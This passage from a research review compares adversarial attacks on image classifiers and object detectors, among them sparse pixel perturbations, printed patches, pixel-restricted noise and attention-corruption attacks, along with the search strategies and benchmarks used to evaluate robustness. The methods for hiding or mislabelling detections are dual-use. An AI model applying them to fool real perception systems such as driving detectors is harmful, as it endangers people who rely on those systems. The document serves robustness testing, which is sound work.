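The two norms can still rank two perturbations differently by size. Changing one colour value by 1 in each of three pixels gives L0 = 3 and L2 = √3, or about 1.7. Changing all three values by 1 in each of two pixels gives L0 = 2 and L2 = √6, or about 2.4. The rules rank the first as better, although it changes more pixels. Clipping the image to the valid brightness range further weakens the relationship between the norms, since adding 1 to a value of 0.7 raises it by only 0.3.

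The attack also caps the number of pixels each candidate can list, at 24 for the small CIFAR-10 images and 150 for ImageNet photographs. Its population has only two members. Mutation moves some of the listed pixels to new positions and draws new values for them, with a 30% chance of zero for each colour channel. A pixel drops out of the perturbation only if all three channels are zero, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%.

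### What the priority rule gained

Williams and Li ran the same algorithm with their rules and with ordinary dominance. They allowed 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. In a targeted attack, the classifier has to output a label that the attacker picked in advance. In each cell below, the first number is for the priority rules and the second for ordinary dominance:

| Test | Success (%) | Changed pixels | Reported L2 |
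|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hardened classifier, any wrong label | 84.4 / 82.5 | 15.0 / 19.6 | 8.0 / 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened classifier, targeted | 44.2 / 8.6 | 18.4 / 23.5 | 11.9 / 21.1 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 98.2 / 98.2 | 113.4 / 133.9 | 40.5 / 68.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 97.6 / 86.3 | 130.6 / 133.8 | 38.9 / 68.4 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet with a noise defence | 98.3 / 98.3 | 139.4 / 139.8 | 91.3 / 91.6 |

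The caption of the CIFAR-10 results appears to swap the targeted and untargeted attacks, so the table follows the paper's text instead. The L2 values may be squared, because they are too large to be Euclidean lengths. Fifteen pixels with three colour channels each can't produce a length above √45, or about 6.7. Squaring would exaggerate the differences between attacks but not change their order.

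The priority rules made a large difference when success was hard to achieve. With them, targeted attacks on the hardened classifier succeeded about five times as often. When nearly every attack succeeded, the rules mainly made the perturbations smaller. They gave almost no gain against the noise defence, which adds random noise to each query. This may be because the noise can make the same perturbation succeed on one query and fail on the next, so the first rule sometimes favours a perturbation that succeeded by chance.

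The comparison is weaker evidence about Pareto searches in general. Under ordinary dominance, a small perturbation that fails is often undominated, and in a population of two it takes up half the places. The 101 candidates in Doan and colleagues' search would leave room for both small perturbations that fail and large ones that succeed. The experiment shows that ordinary dominance works badly with a tiny population, which matters mainly to attackers who want to save queries by keeping the population that small.

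The rules seem to matter more than the evolutionary search around them. Williams and Li also added their rules to Sparse-RS, a random search that changes a limited number of pixels. Its targeted attacks on the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier then succeeded 44.2% of the time, the same rate as their own algorithm, but changed about three more pixels. Removing crossover from their own algorithm did not affect its performance.

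They also compared three white-box attacks. One, Homotopy Attack, is a weighted-sum method because it adds a weighted L0 penalty to the loss. It fooled the hardened classifier on 23.2% of images and changed 73 pixels on average. This result is weak evidence against weighted sums, because Homotopy Attack relies on far more queries than the 1,000 it had here.

All these tests used classifiers, where success is a single yes or no. A detector may find four objects in one scene. If success means hiding all four, the rules place no limit on noise until the last object vanishes, even if the first three vanish under a perturbation a tenth the size of the one that hides all four. The tester could rank candidates first by the number of hidden objects and keep the smallest perturbation found for each number. This would recover one point on the Pareto front for each number of hidden objects, but it would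 require a larger population.

### Limiting where the image may change

Recent attacks on detectors fix other properties of the perturbation in advance. BlackCAtt (Navaratnarajah et al.) fixes which pixels may change. It first uses a tool called ReX to look for a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for a detection, meaning that the detector still finds the object when a neutral value replaces all the other pixels. ReX hides parts of the image, queries the detector and ranks pixels by how much the detection depends on them. It needs no access to the model's weights.

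The set of pixels that a detection depends on often extends beyond the object. For a recent YOLO model, 62% of these sets lay at least partly outside the detector's box, so confining the noise to the box would exclude some of these pixels.

BlackCAtt first tries changing the sufficient pixels outside the box, then those inside, then the whole set, because changes outside tend to be smaller and harder to notice. In a preliminary test on YOLO with a single change and no search, altering the pixels outside removed the detection in 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for those inside. The successful changes outside covered about 950 pixels on average, compared with 3,000 inside. Once an attack succeeds, BlackCAtt reduces the strength of the noise and the number of changed pixels for as long as the attack still works.

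The basic versions of BlackCAtt need only the labelled boxes, not the confidence scores. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared them with two baselines, uniform noise over the whole image and noise in a band around the box. They measured visibility by LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images. With LPIPS at or below 0.05, BlackCAtt removed 28% to 33% of detections on YOLO, while the band of noise removed 10% and the uniform noise almost none. Both baselines are weak, since neither adjusts the noise in response to the detector's output.

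A harder test takes attacks that do learn from the scores and confines them to the sufficient pixels. These are the results for Square Attack on YOLO, with the same limit on the L2 norm in both versions:

| Goal | Success, whole image | Success, sufficient pixels | Share of the image changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 27.7% | 24.0% | 98.7% → 7.2% |
| Change its label | 5.4% | 1.3% | 98.5% → 5.6% |
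| Add a false detection | 79.2% | 70.4% | 98.9% → 5.1% |

Restricting Square Attack to the sufficient pixels, less than 10% of the image, lowered its success rate at removing detections by less than four percentage points, but its success rate at changing labels fell by three quarters. Some loss is expected, because the unrestricted attack could also make any perturbation of those pixels. A restriction can raise the success rate only by making a short search more efficient, as it did slightly when PRFA tried to add false detections (56.4% with the restriction, 55.6% without).

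Both versions of Square Attack used up most of the L2 limit, so changing fewer pixels didn't make each change fainter. When adding false detections, the restricted version changed a twentieth of the image with nearly the same average L2 norm, so each change must have been roughly four times as strong. LPIPS still fell from 0.029 to 0.011, which suggests that the concentrated noise was less visible overall.

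Finding the sufficient pixels takes about 2,125 calls to the detector per image, while Square Attack needed 274 queries on average to remove a detection. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that the attacker has to find the pixels only once and can reuse them for all three goals. But unrestricted Square Attack averaged about 1,220 queries for the three goals together, so reusing the pixels doesn't save queries overall here. The method makes more sense for a developer who wants to know which pixels a detection depends on and can query the model freely.

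Because the restriction depends on the pixel ranking, the attack also works poorly when that ranking is noisy. An image may contain several separate sets of pixels that are each sufficient for the same detection, and BlackCAtt attacks only one of them, which may explain some of its failures.

A smaller experiment used 200 images with several detections each instead of one. Square Attack's detection removal rate was only 4.4% without the restriction and 4.2% with it. On RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, the restriction had a larger effect with single objects, cutting the removal rate from 8.1% to 4.7%.

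### Enlarging a patch only when needed

A printed patch is plainly visible, so its area is a more useful limit than the strength of its colours. PatchBandit, the patch attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, treats area and queries as budgets. It starts with the smallest patch on a fixed ladder of sizes and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a place for the patch. The attack keeps an uncertain estimate of which kinds of place work best, draws a random version of that estimate, and takes the best place under it. Promising places come up often, but others still get a chance.
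2. Test several random variations of the patch's colours and shift the colours towards the variations that lowered the detector's confidence most.
3. Stop if the attack has succeeded or the queries have run out.
4. Move to the next larger size if the confidence has not fallen any further for a set number of rounds.

Each patch size is a cap on area, and the attack raises the cap until it succeeds. It then stops, whereas a full sweep would go on to look for stronger attacks with larger patches. The number of rounds the attack waits before enlarging the patch sets how many queries the attacker will use to keep it small.

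A patch succeeds only if the detector's confidence in the original class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at or below 0.10 on the plain image with the patch in it. A patch that works only on average over rotated or rescaled views doesn't count.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared the growing patch with patches of fixed size. Each cell gives the share of successful attacks, followed by the median area of the patch as a share of the image:

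| Detector | Growing patch | Fixed, 160 pixels wide | Fixed, 80 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5%, area 8.3% | 71.1%, area 14.8% | 48.2%, area 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7%, area 0.9% | 79.6%, area 14.8% | 66.2%, area 3.7% |
| YOLOS (transformer-based) | 59.1%, area 8.3% | 55.4%, area 14.8% | 36.0%, area 3.7% |

On all three detectors, the growing patch succeeded more often than the large fixed one while covering less of the image. It also used more queries (a median of 290 against 35 on YOLOS, for example), so some of its advantage may come from a longer search. Waiting less time before growing the patch roughly halved the median queries on YOLOv5, from 1,079 to 529, without reducing success or changing the median area. With the original wait, the attack seems to have wasted queries on patches that were too small.

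The method for choosing places contributed less than the paper's conclusion suggests. A variant that ignored the features of each place did slightly better on YOLOv5, with 78.9% success.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues measure efficiency by multiplying the number of queries by the patch area, which turns the two budgets back into one score. Minimising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the logarithms, so halving the queries improves the score as much as halving the area. By this measure, the large fixed patch is the most efficient choice on YOLOv5, although it is the most conspicuous. An attacker who cares about visibility would do better to consider queries and area separately.

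Some other figures appear inconsistent. The median number of queries on YOLOv5 is 1,079 in one table but 49 in another and in the text. A column labelled as the drop in confidence shows 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, yet nearly 90% of the attacks counted as successes, which required a drop of at least 0.25. MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't name the dataset or give the number of test images. They tested only variants of their own attack under the strict definition and took the results of rival attacks from other papers, which measured success in different ways.

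They also printed a patch for a bottle and photographed it in four arrangements. YOLOv5 made an error in all four. In two of them it still reported a bottle, though in the wrong place, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, so neither would pass the strict test.

### Who sets the cap?

One objection is that a cap is as arbitrary as a weight. In the five-point example, a size cap of 3.9 gives an overlap of 0.9, and a cap of 4 gives 0.4. A small difference in the tester's arbitrary choice of cap could therefore make a detector look robust or fragile.

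The usual reply is that the threat model supplies the cap. A threat model describes what attackers can see, what they can change and what resources they have. If the attacker has to put a sticker on a road sign, the sign limits the sticker's area. A service that blocks accounts after 1,000 requests a day limits the number of queries. The deployed system's confidence threshold determines when an object counts as missed. A tester can look up or measure these quantities. A weight is harder to justify because it sets how many changed pixels are equivalent to one point of confidence, and nothing in the attacker's situation determines that rate.

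The reply works only if the cap comes from the threat model, and often it doesn't. Williams and Li took their limits of 24 and 150 pixels from earlier work on Sparse-RS. The threat model in the PatchBandit paper specifies a square patch and an attacker who sees the scores, but not how large a patch could go unnoticed or why a confidence of 0.10 is low enough. A cap is even harder to justify for small digital perturbations, since no physical surface limits them and none of the common norms reliably measures what people notice.

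The choice of which quantity to cap can matter as much as the value of the cap. In experiments by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, Sparse-RS could change only 0.5% of the pixels, but by any amount. It removed 76.9% of YOLO's detections, while Square Attack removed 27.7% under the L2 limit. The attacks differ in other ways too, but a tester who considered only faint noise would have missed the model's weakness to a few strong changes.

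If the threat model gives only a rough figure, the tester can run the attack at two or three caps around it. For a sticker that could be 10 to 15 centimetres wide, the tester could try both widths. The exact cap is unimportant if the results are similar, but if they differ sharply, the tester needs either a better estimate of the attacker's limits or more points on the front.

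## Whether a Pareto search is worth its queries

A tester who needs several points on the Pareto front can run one Pareto search or several searches with different weights or caps. Supporters of the two approaches disagree first about whether, for the same number of queries, a Pareto search finds better perturbations than a weighted sum, or at least a more useful set of them.

Whether a Pareto search is worth its queries may depend on what the tester wants. A tester who already knows the right weights for the objectives wants the perturbation with the lowest weighted score, while one without weights wants good perturbations of many sizes. A search could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

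### What the published attacks spend

The published settings give a rough idea of the cost per image:

| Attack | Type of search | Setting | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly effect | Pareto | 101 masks at the start, then 101 in each of 100 iterations | about 10,200 |
| TM-EVO | weighted sum | 32 candidates in each of up to 400 generations | at most 12,800 |
| GARSDC | weighted sum | fixed cap | at most 4,000 |

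The figure for the butterfly-effect search assumes that it evaluates every candidate, but TM-EVO's maximum is still higher. TM-EVO may also query the detector again for each child, to check that removing noise has left the confidence unchanged, which would raise its maximum to about 25,000. But TM-EVO stops at the first successful attack, and all 100 of its runs succeeded, so it probably used far fewer queries. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues report run times but not query counts.

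GARSDC's average query count ranged from 1,837 on ATSS to 3,106 on FCOS. These averages exclude the work of building its first population on two substitute detectors, which needs no queries to the target.

### One Pareto run or several weighted runs

The usual argument for a Pareto search is that one run replaces several weighted runs. The Pareto search's 10,200 queries would cover two and a half weighted runs at GARSDC's query cap, or four at its average of about 2,500 queries over six detectors. By this count, the Pareto search uses fewer queries if a tester wants five or more trade-offs. Weighted runs may also return the same perturbation for different weights, which raises the number of queries per distinct result.

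This ratio doesn't settle the question, because the attacks differ in much more than how they treat the objectives:

- **Start.** GARSDC starts from perturbations that already work on other detectors. Doan and colleagues start from random noise and the unchanged image.
- **Search space.** GARSDC can change any pixel, but only by up to 5% of the brightness range. The butterfly-effect masks can change a pixel by any amount, but only in the right half of the image.
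- **Stopping rule.** The butterfly-effect search always runs for 100 iterations, while TM-EVO stops as soon as it succeeds.

A Pareto search with GARSDC's starting perturbations might need far fewer than 10,200 queries, and GARSDC would probably need more without them.

A weighted run can put all 4,000 queries into one perturbation, whereas the butterfly-effect search uses only about 100 per candidate, although crossover lets candidates share progress. A set of 101 perturbations is of little use if a single weighted run finds one that dominates most of them.

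Weighted searches can also produce several trade-offs with fewer queries than the ratio suggests. Each run can start from the result of the previous one, and the attacker can save every candidate that no other tested candidate dominates. TM-EVO begins near the unchanged image and gradually accepts more noise, so a record of its candidates would form part of a front without extra queries.

### When the weights are known in advance

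The most direct comparison of the two kinds of search comes from software engineering. *The Weights can be Harmful* (Chen and Li, 2022) compares them on 38 problems with two or three objectives, such as choosing compiler settings that reduce both delay and memory use. Chen and Li fixed the weights, gave both searches the same budget, and scored the results by those weights. For the Pareto search, they took the candidate in the final population with the best weighted score. For the weighted search, they paired four search methods with four ways of rescaling the objectives and used the best pairing in each case.

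Although this set-up favours the weighted search, NSGA-II did better in 421 of 540 cases with two objectives and worse in 75. With three objectives its lead was smaller, and it did better in 34 of 64 cases.

Chen and Li explain the result partly by local optima. In their example, five candidates compete for four places, and the search minimises two equally weighted objectives. The candidate (5, 5.5) has the worst weighted score, 5.25, so a weighted search drops it, even though it is the closest of the five to the best possible result, which scores 4. NSGA-II keeps it because no other candidate dominates it, and instead drops (8, 2), which (7, 2) dominates. On a detector, the equivalent might be a noisy perturbation that already hides a bicycle. Its weighted score is poor, but it could become the best candidate once the search removes the unnecessary noise.

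Their other explanation is that a weighted search often rescales each objective by the lowest and highest values it has found so far, which may be far from the true range. This applies less to detectors, because the remaining overlap always lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker can calculate the largest possible L2 size from the image.

The query budget matters most for attacks. Chen and Li allowed between 300 and 50,000 evaluations, depending on the problem, aiming to run both searches until they had almost stopped improving. Before that point, the weighted search reached a given quality with fewer evaluations, so they recommend it when the budget is tight. Attacks on detectors often have tight budgets. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, PRFA used an average of 3,220 to 3,925 of its 4,000 queries, depending on the detector, so many runs probably ended only because the queries ran out.

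### Fewer queries or fewer changed pixels

Bartlett and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used differential evolution to attack image classifiers, which is closer to the subject of this report. Each candidate is a list of pixels to change, with a new colour for each, and the lists start very short. To make a new candidate, the algorithm adds pixels, deletes one, or changes colours with the differential-evolution formula, each with a probability of one third.

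The five variants differ in how they choose survivors. One selects only on the classifier's error, while the other four, including versions of NSGA-II and MOEA/D, also favour changing fewer pixels. Each variant keeps 20 candidates per generation and runs for at most 600 generations, or about 12,000 candidates in total, stopping 20 generations after the first success. Bartlett and colleagues ran each variant ten times for every pairing of photograph and classifier.

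The single-objective variant was the fastest and fooled the classifiers significantly more often than any other. The NSGA-II variant changed fewer pixels, partly because of the stopping rule. Each search tests about 400 more candidates after its first success, and while the single-objective variant uses these to select for a more confident error, the NSGA-II variant also selects for fewer changed pixels.

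The study has no variant that minimises a single weighted sum of the error and the number of changed pixels. The MOEA/D variant comes closest, because it uses many weighted sums at once. Its median success rate was 100%, the same as for the single-objective variant, but it changed far more pixels than any other variant. This is weak evidence about how a single weighted sum would perform, because MOEA/D has to spread its 20 candidates over the whole range of weights.

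Cleaning up afterwards may matter more than the choice of search. When Bartlett and colleagues undid unnecessary changes to one photograph of a spaniel, the results were:

| Variant | Changed pixels after the search | Changed pixels after clean-up | Clean-up rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objective | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

The clean-up almost eliminated NSGA-II's advantage on this photograph. Each round takes at least one query, so the clean-up added few queries for the single-objective variant but many for MOEA/D. One photograph is weak evidence, and the paper's text gives a reduction of only about 40% for NSGA-II, which doesn't match the table. Still, judging by the table, a low-query alternative to a Pareto search may be to find any successful attack and then remove as much of it as possible, which prioritises success over size.

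### Measuring recovery of a known front

Neither study could compare its results with the true front in every case. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison possible by keeping the search space small, with four kinds of corruption at six levels each, from none to severe, for 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. For photographs, the corruptions were speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. The other tests altered text for a model that recognises paraphrases, and programming tasks for a model that writes code.

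Arif and colleagues measured how quickly their NSGA-II search, TESTNAV, found the combinations on the true Pareto fronts. The two objectives were the drop in the model's performance and the resemblance between altered and original inputs. They evaluated all 1,296 combinations in each test to find the true fronts. They used two measures of resemblance, which gave eight fronts with 12 to 30 combinations each.

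Two of the methods it was compared with, a greedy search and a genetic algorithm, gave each combination a single score, the smaller of its performance drop and its resemblance. The greedy search moved to the best neighbouring combination and restarted when no neighbour had a better score. The table gives the share of the true front found, averaged over the course of the search, so a search that finds the front earlier gets a higher number. A search in random order gets about 0.5.

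| Test and measure of resemblance | Size of true front | NSGA-II | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 27 | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 |
| Photographs, KID | 27 | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 |
| Paraphrases, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** |
| Paraphrases, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 |
| Code (HumanEval), chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** |
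| Code (HumanEval), BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 |
| Code (MBPP), chrF | 24 | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 |
| Code (MBPP), BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 |

NSGA-II was best in only three of the eight settings, although these include both with photographs. It recovered the whole front after checking between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations, up to 2.15 times faster than the rivals that also recovered it. The upper end of that range saves little over checking combinations in random order, which would find the last of 12 to 30 points after about 92% to 97% of the combinations, on average.

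Arif and colleagues conclude that a Pareto search helps when the front is broad. This makes sense, because their single score is highest where the performance drop and the resemblance are both fairly high, so a search that maximises it tends away from the ends of the front. However, the number of points is not a reliable sign of breadth, since the greedy search did better on the largest front, which had 30 points.

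The evidence for the Pareto search is weaker than it looks. Arif and colleagues tuned NSGA-II in 5,120 runs on the same eight settings, then gave the genetic algorithm the values that suited NSGA-II. A search for resemblance alone, which ignored the model's performance, scored between 0.612 and 0.771, about as well as NSGA-II. Because the single score was a minimum, the experiment doesn't show how a weighted sum would have done, especially one run with several different weights.

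### From four settings to two million pixel values

A budget of 10,200 queries would cover TESTNAV's whole search space almost eight times. The same budget isn't enough to change each value one at a time in an image with two million values. The problems in Chen and Li's study are also small, with 3 to 143 variables.

This difference could reverse the result. If a search can get close to the front, a varied population helps it avoid dead ends. If it can't, moving away from the starting point probably matters more, and a single score gives a clearer direction. Crossover may also work less well in a Pareto search. Chen and Li note that parents from distant parts of the front are less likely to produce a good child. For example, a mixture of a faint mask and a strong one may be too weak to hide a car but still noticeable.

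TESTNAV's fronts are also likely to be smoother than those from attacks on a detector. TESTNAV averages each evaluation over a whole test set (10,000 images for photographs). An attack on a detector usually targets a single image, and the front for a single image has steps.

A smaller search space could make a Pareto search more competitive, and there are several ways to get one:

- *Describe the perturbation with fewer numbers.* The attack in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* searches a structured space with few dimensions. The paper reports 10 to 20 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks on classifiers.
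- *Separate where from how much.* Wang and colleagues use an algorithm designed for large problems in which most values should stay at zero. It keeps one record of the best change for each pixel and another of which pixels to change, so it can drop a pixel without losing what it has learned about its colour.
- *Restrict the area.* GARSDC's genetic search did much better on random patches than on the whole image, and BlackCAtt (Navaratnarajah and colleagues) limits the changes to pixels that a detection depends on.

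Reducing the search space can exclude good perturbations, so a Pareto search might find almost all of the smaller space's Pareto front and still make a detector look more robust than it is.

### An experiment that would decide

No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of search on the same detector with equal budgets. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues left this to future work, and the comparisons by MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't include a Pareto search.

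A fair test would change only the rule for choosing survivors. Chen and Li did this with NSGA-II and their single-objective genetic algorithm, which share the same crossover and mutation. On detectors, both searches would also need the same first population, the same limits on the perturbation and the same two objectives, for instance L2 size and remaining overlap. Four methods could then compete:

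1. NSGA-II with the whole budget.
2. One weighted search with the whole budget.
3. Five weighted searches with a fifth of the budget each, where each starts from the previous result.
4. A search for damage alone, followed by a clean-up.

The first three should have access to the same clean-up, and the query budget should include the clean-up and any trial runs used to choose weights. Running the comparison at budgets of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 queries would show whether the weighted search leads early and then falls behind, as it did in software engineering.

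Which search wins could depend on the score used. Chen and Li object that earlier comparisons used measures such as hypervolume, which don't take the weights into account and so disadvantage the weighted search. A weighted score alone would leave out most of what a Pareto search finds. The experiment should report both kinds of score, along with the lowest overlap found at a few fixed sizes, which a tester can interpret directly. For every method, the scores should cover all the candidates it tested, because a weighted search may find good trade-offs before it reaches its final result.

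Including one search space small enough to check completely, as in TESTNAV, would also help. For example, a plain square patch with 100 possible positions, four sizes and eight colours gives 3,200 combinations, fewer than GARSDC's cap for a single image. The experimenter could compute the true front for each image, with patch area as the size objective, and measure how much of it each method finds with a few hundred queries. Comparing these results with those for pixel noise would show whether the size of the search space determines which method performs better.

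The computing time is manageable. With three detectors, 30 images, four methods and five repetitions, the pixel-noise part takes 18 million queries at the largest budget, or about 50 hours at 100 images per second.

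## What the trade-offs reveal about detectors

The second dispute is about how to interpret a measured front. If small perturbations ruin one detector's output but not another's, the first detector may be more fragile. The search may also have worked better on that detector, or the chosen measures of perturbation size and damage may have favoured the other one.

Suppose the same search reaches a remaining overlap of 0.3 on detector X and 0.6 on detector Y, both at an L2 size of 4. These are only upper bounds on the lowest overlaps possible at that size, so Y's could be 0.2. X certainly has a weakness, but we can't tell whether Y is more robust because nobody knows how close the search came to Y's true front.

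Transformer-based detectors are a good test case because the published results seem to contradict one another.

### Are transformers more fragile?

Doan and colleagues found that smaller perturbations did more damage to DETR than to YOLOv5. In one street scene, obvious noise on the right had little visible effect on YOLOv5's boxes on the left, while much fainter noise made DETR shrink its box around a car there. They suggest attention is the cause because it connects any two regions of an image directly. A convolution combines only neighbouring values, so a local change has to spread through many layers to reach the other side.

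The explanation based on attention is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. YOLOv5 also made errors far from the noise, and it differs from DETR in much more than attention. Doan and colleagues trained 25 copies of each model from different random starting points, so a single unusual copy probably didn't cause the result, but this doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effects of the other differences. They also plotted only the best perturbation on each objective, so the plots don't compare the detectors at equal perturbation sizes.

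McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Their attack, TM-EVO, produced perturbations with a smaller L2 size than EvoAttack's on Faster R-CNN but not on DETR, and they infer that perturbations for DETR can be shrunk only a little. But an improvement over EvoAttack doesn't show how much noise each detector tolerates. Suppose EvoAttack needs a perturbation of size 10 on one detector and 30 on another, and TM-EVO lowers these to 9.5 and 21. The improvement is 5% on the first detector and 30% on the second, yet the first is still easier to attack.

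The confidence threshold of 0.9 could also affect this comparison. If a detector usually gives real objects a confidence of 0.99, its confidence must drop more to go below the threshold than that of a detector that usually gives them 0.92, even if both react to noise in the same way.

Winter and colleagues, at the French research institute CEA List, found that recent attacks transferred poorly to DINO, a successor of DETR. The three studies answer different questions:

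| Study | Detectors compared | Perturbation made on | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly effect | DETR, YOLOv5 | the detector under test | KITTI | overlap, size and distance |
| TM-EVO | DETR, Faster R-CNN | the detector under test | COCO and KITTI | noise needed to hide all objects |
| CEA benchmark | seven, including DETR and DINO | mostly other detectors | VOC2007 | loss of accuracy |

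A detector can resist perturbations made on other models and still fail when an attacker searches for a perturbation on the detector itself. Low damage in a transfer test may only mean that the substitute model was a poor match for the detector.

### How the CEA benchmark separates kinds of damage

Winter and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier papers used different data, limits and definitions of success. They took seven detectors trained on COCO and tested them on VOC2007, another standard collection of photographs. They covered only digital perturbations spread over the whole image, because it is hard to compare how much a visible patch and faint noise each alter an image.

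They ran four attacks:

- **OSFD** distorts the image features that a substitute detector relies on, and accepts any kind of error.
- **EBAD** changes labels. It combines several substitutes and adjusts their influence by querying a victim model for its loss.
- **CAA** also changes labels, and uses context such as which objects usually appear together.
- **PhantomSponges** adds the same perturbation to every image to create false objects while keeping the real detections.

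Besides mAP, the benchmark uses two measures of damage. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it shows whether the detector still finds objects, regardless of their labels. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. For each object, only the most confident box with enough overlap counts.

An invented image with ten cars, all correctly detected at first, shows how the two measures differ:

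| Effect of the attack | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| five cars become "truck" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| five cars vanish | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ten very confident false boxes appear | below 1.0 | 1.0 |

A car that the detector misses lowers CSR just as much as one it mislabels, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. A tester needs both CSR and APloc to tell these two failures apart.

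The results mostly match the aims of the attacks. When EBAD attacked YOLOv3, CSR fell by 51.0% and APloc by only 19.5%, as expected from an attack on labels. OSFD had the reverse effect. With a perturbation made on YOLOv3, DETR's mAP fell by 89.5% and its APloc dropped to about 5%, but it still found and correctly labelled about 31% of the objects. Confident false boxes must therefore account for much of the lost accuracy. One can't tell from mAP alone whether a system misses pedestrians or detects extra ones, though the difference might matter a great deal to drivers.

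### Does the feature extractor explain the result?

The table gives the drop in mAP as a percentage of each detector's score on clean images. CAA and EBAD had access to both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN while making their perturbations.

| Detector | Feature extractor | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30, victim YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
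| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

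PhantomSponges did much less damage, between 2.3% and 19.1%, which is unsurprising for a single perturbation that has to work on every image.

Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. The figures support this for DINO but not for DETR. Under CAA and EBAD, DETR lost more accuracy than FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same type of feature extractor. YOLOX, also convolutional, lost only 10.6% and 12.1%. Attention in a detector therefore doesn't predict resistance to these attacks.

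A detector's feature extractor predicts its vulnerability better than whether it contains a transformer. DETR extracts features with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and adds its transformer afterwards. The version of DINO that Winter and colleagues tested extracts features with Swin-L, a transformer. OSFD damaged DINO most when the perturbation came from Mask R-CNN, the only source with a Swin feature extractor. The match between source and target seems to matter, as Liang and colleagues also found when they chose substitutes for GARSDC.

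Size and age may also contribute. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) list DETR with ResNet-50 at about 40 million parameters and DINO with Swin-L at about 217 million in *Corrupting Attention*. DINO and YOLOX are the newest detectors in the benchmark, and Winter and colleagues acknowledge that neither served as a source model, which partly explains why both look robust. A cleaner test would include DINO with both ResNet-50 and Swin-L, and make perturbations on each.

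### DINO under direct attack

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked DINO with full access to its weights. Their method targets the attention scores, which control how much each position in the image draws on every other position. For positions inside the detected boxes, the attack corrupts a set of scores by making them all equal, reversing their order, shuffling them, or moving the peak to the least relevant position. Ten gradient steps then change the image so that the detector's real scores approach the corrupted ones.

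The direct attack lowered the mAP of DINO with Swin-L on COCO from 56.8 to 1.44 without changing any pixel value by more than 8 of 255 levels. Five transferred attacks left it between 42.3 and 50.7, although they were allowed changes twice as large. Random noise within the direct attack's limit left it at 56.2. So small damaging perturbations exist for DINO despite its resistance in the CEA benchmark, but the transferred attacks did not find them.

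How robust DINO looks depends on the attacker's choice of target. Setting all attention scores equal left DINO with 4.73 mAP, while reversing their order left it with 1.44. For DETR with ResNet-50, equal scores lowered accuracy more, leaving 0.97 mAP against 1.28 for reversed order. With equal scores for both, DINO keeps 8.3% of its clean accuracy and DETR keeps 2.3%. With the more damaging target for each, DINO keeps 2.5%, almost the same as DETR.

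Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Give Me Your Attention* that ordinary gradient attacks act mainly on the values that attention passes along and hardly change the attention weights. A transformer can therefore be more vulnerable than an attack designed for convolutional networks suggests.

These results don't show whether attention makes transformers more fragile than convolutional detectors, because Jayasundara and colleagues tested only detection transformers. Their attack also changes the features that reach the attention layers, so some of the damage may come from those features and not from the corrupted attention. The researchers leave the cause to future work.

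Attacks transferred between DETR and DINO provide further evidence that the feature extractor affects transfer. Perturbations made on DETR with ResNet-50 lowered the mAP of DINO with ResNet-50 from 49.2 to 12.19, a loss of about 75%. That is far more than DINO with Swin-L lost to any attack in the CEA benchmark, though the attacks and data differ. Transfer from DINO to DETR was almost as strong. Jayasundara and colleagues also report that *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) found good transfer among DETR variants but much weaker transfer from them to Faster R-CNN. Transfer between the two families is therefore poor in both directions, so it doesn't show that either is more robust.

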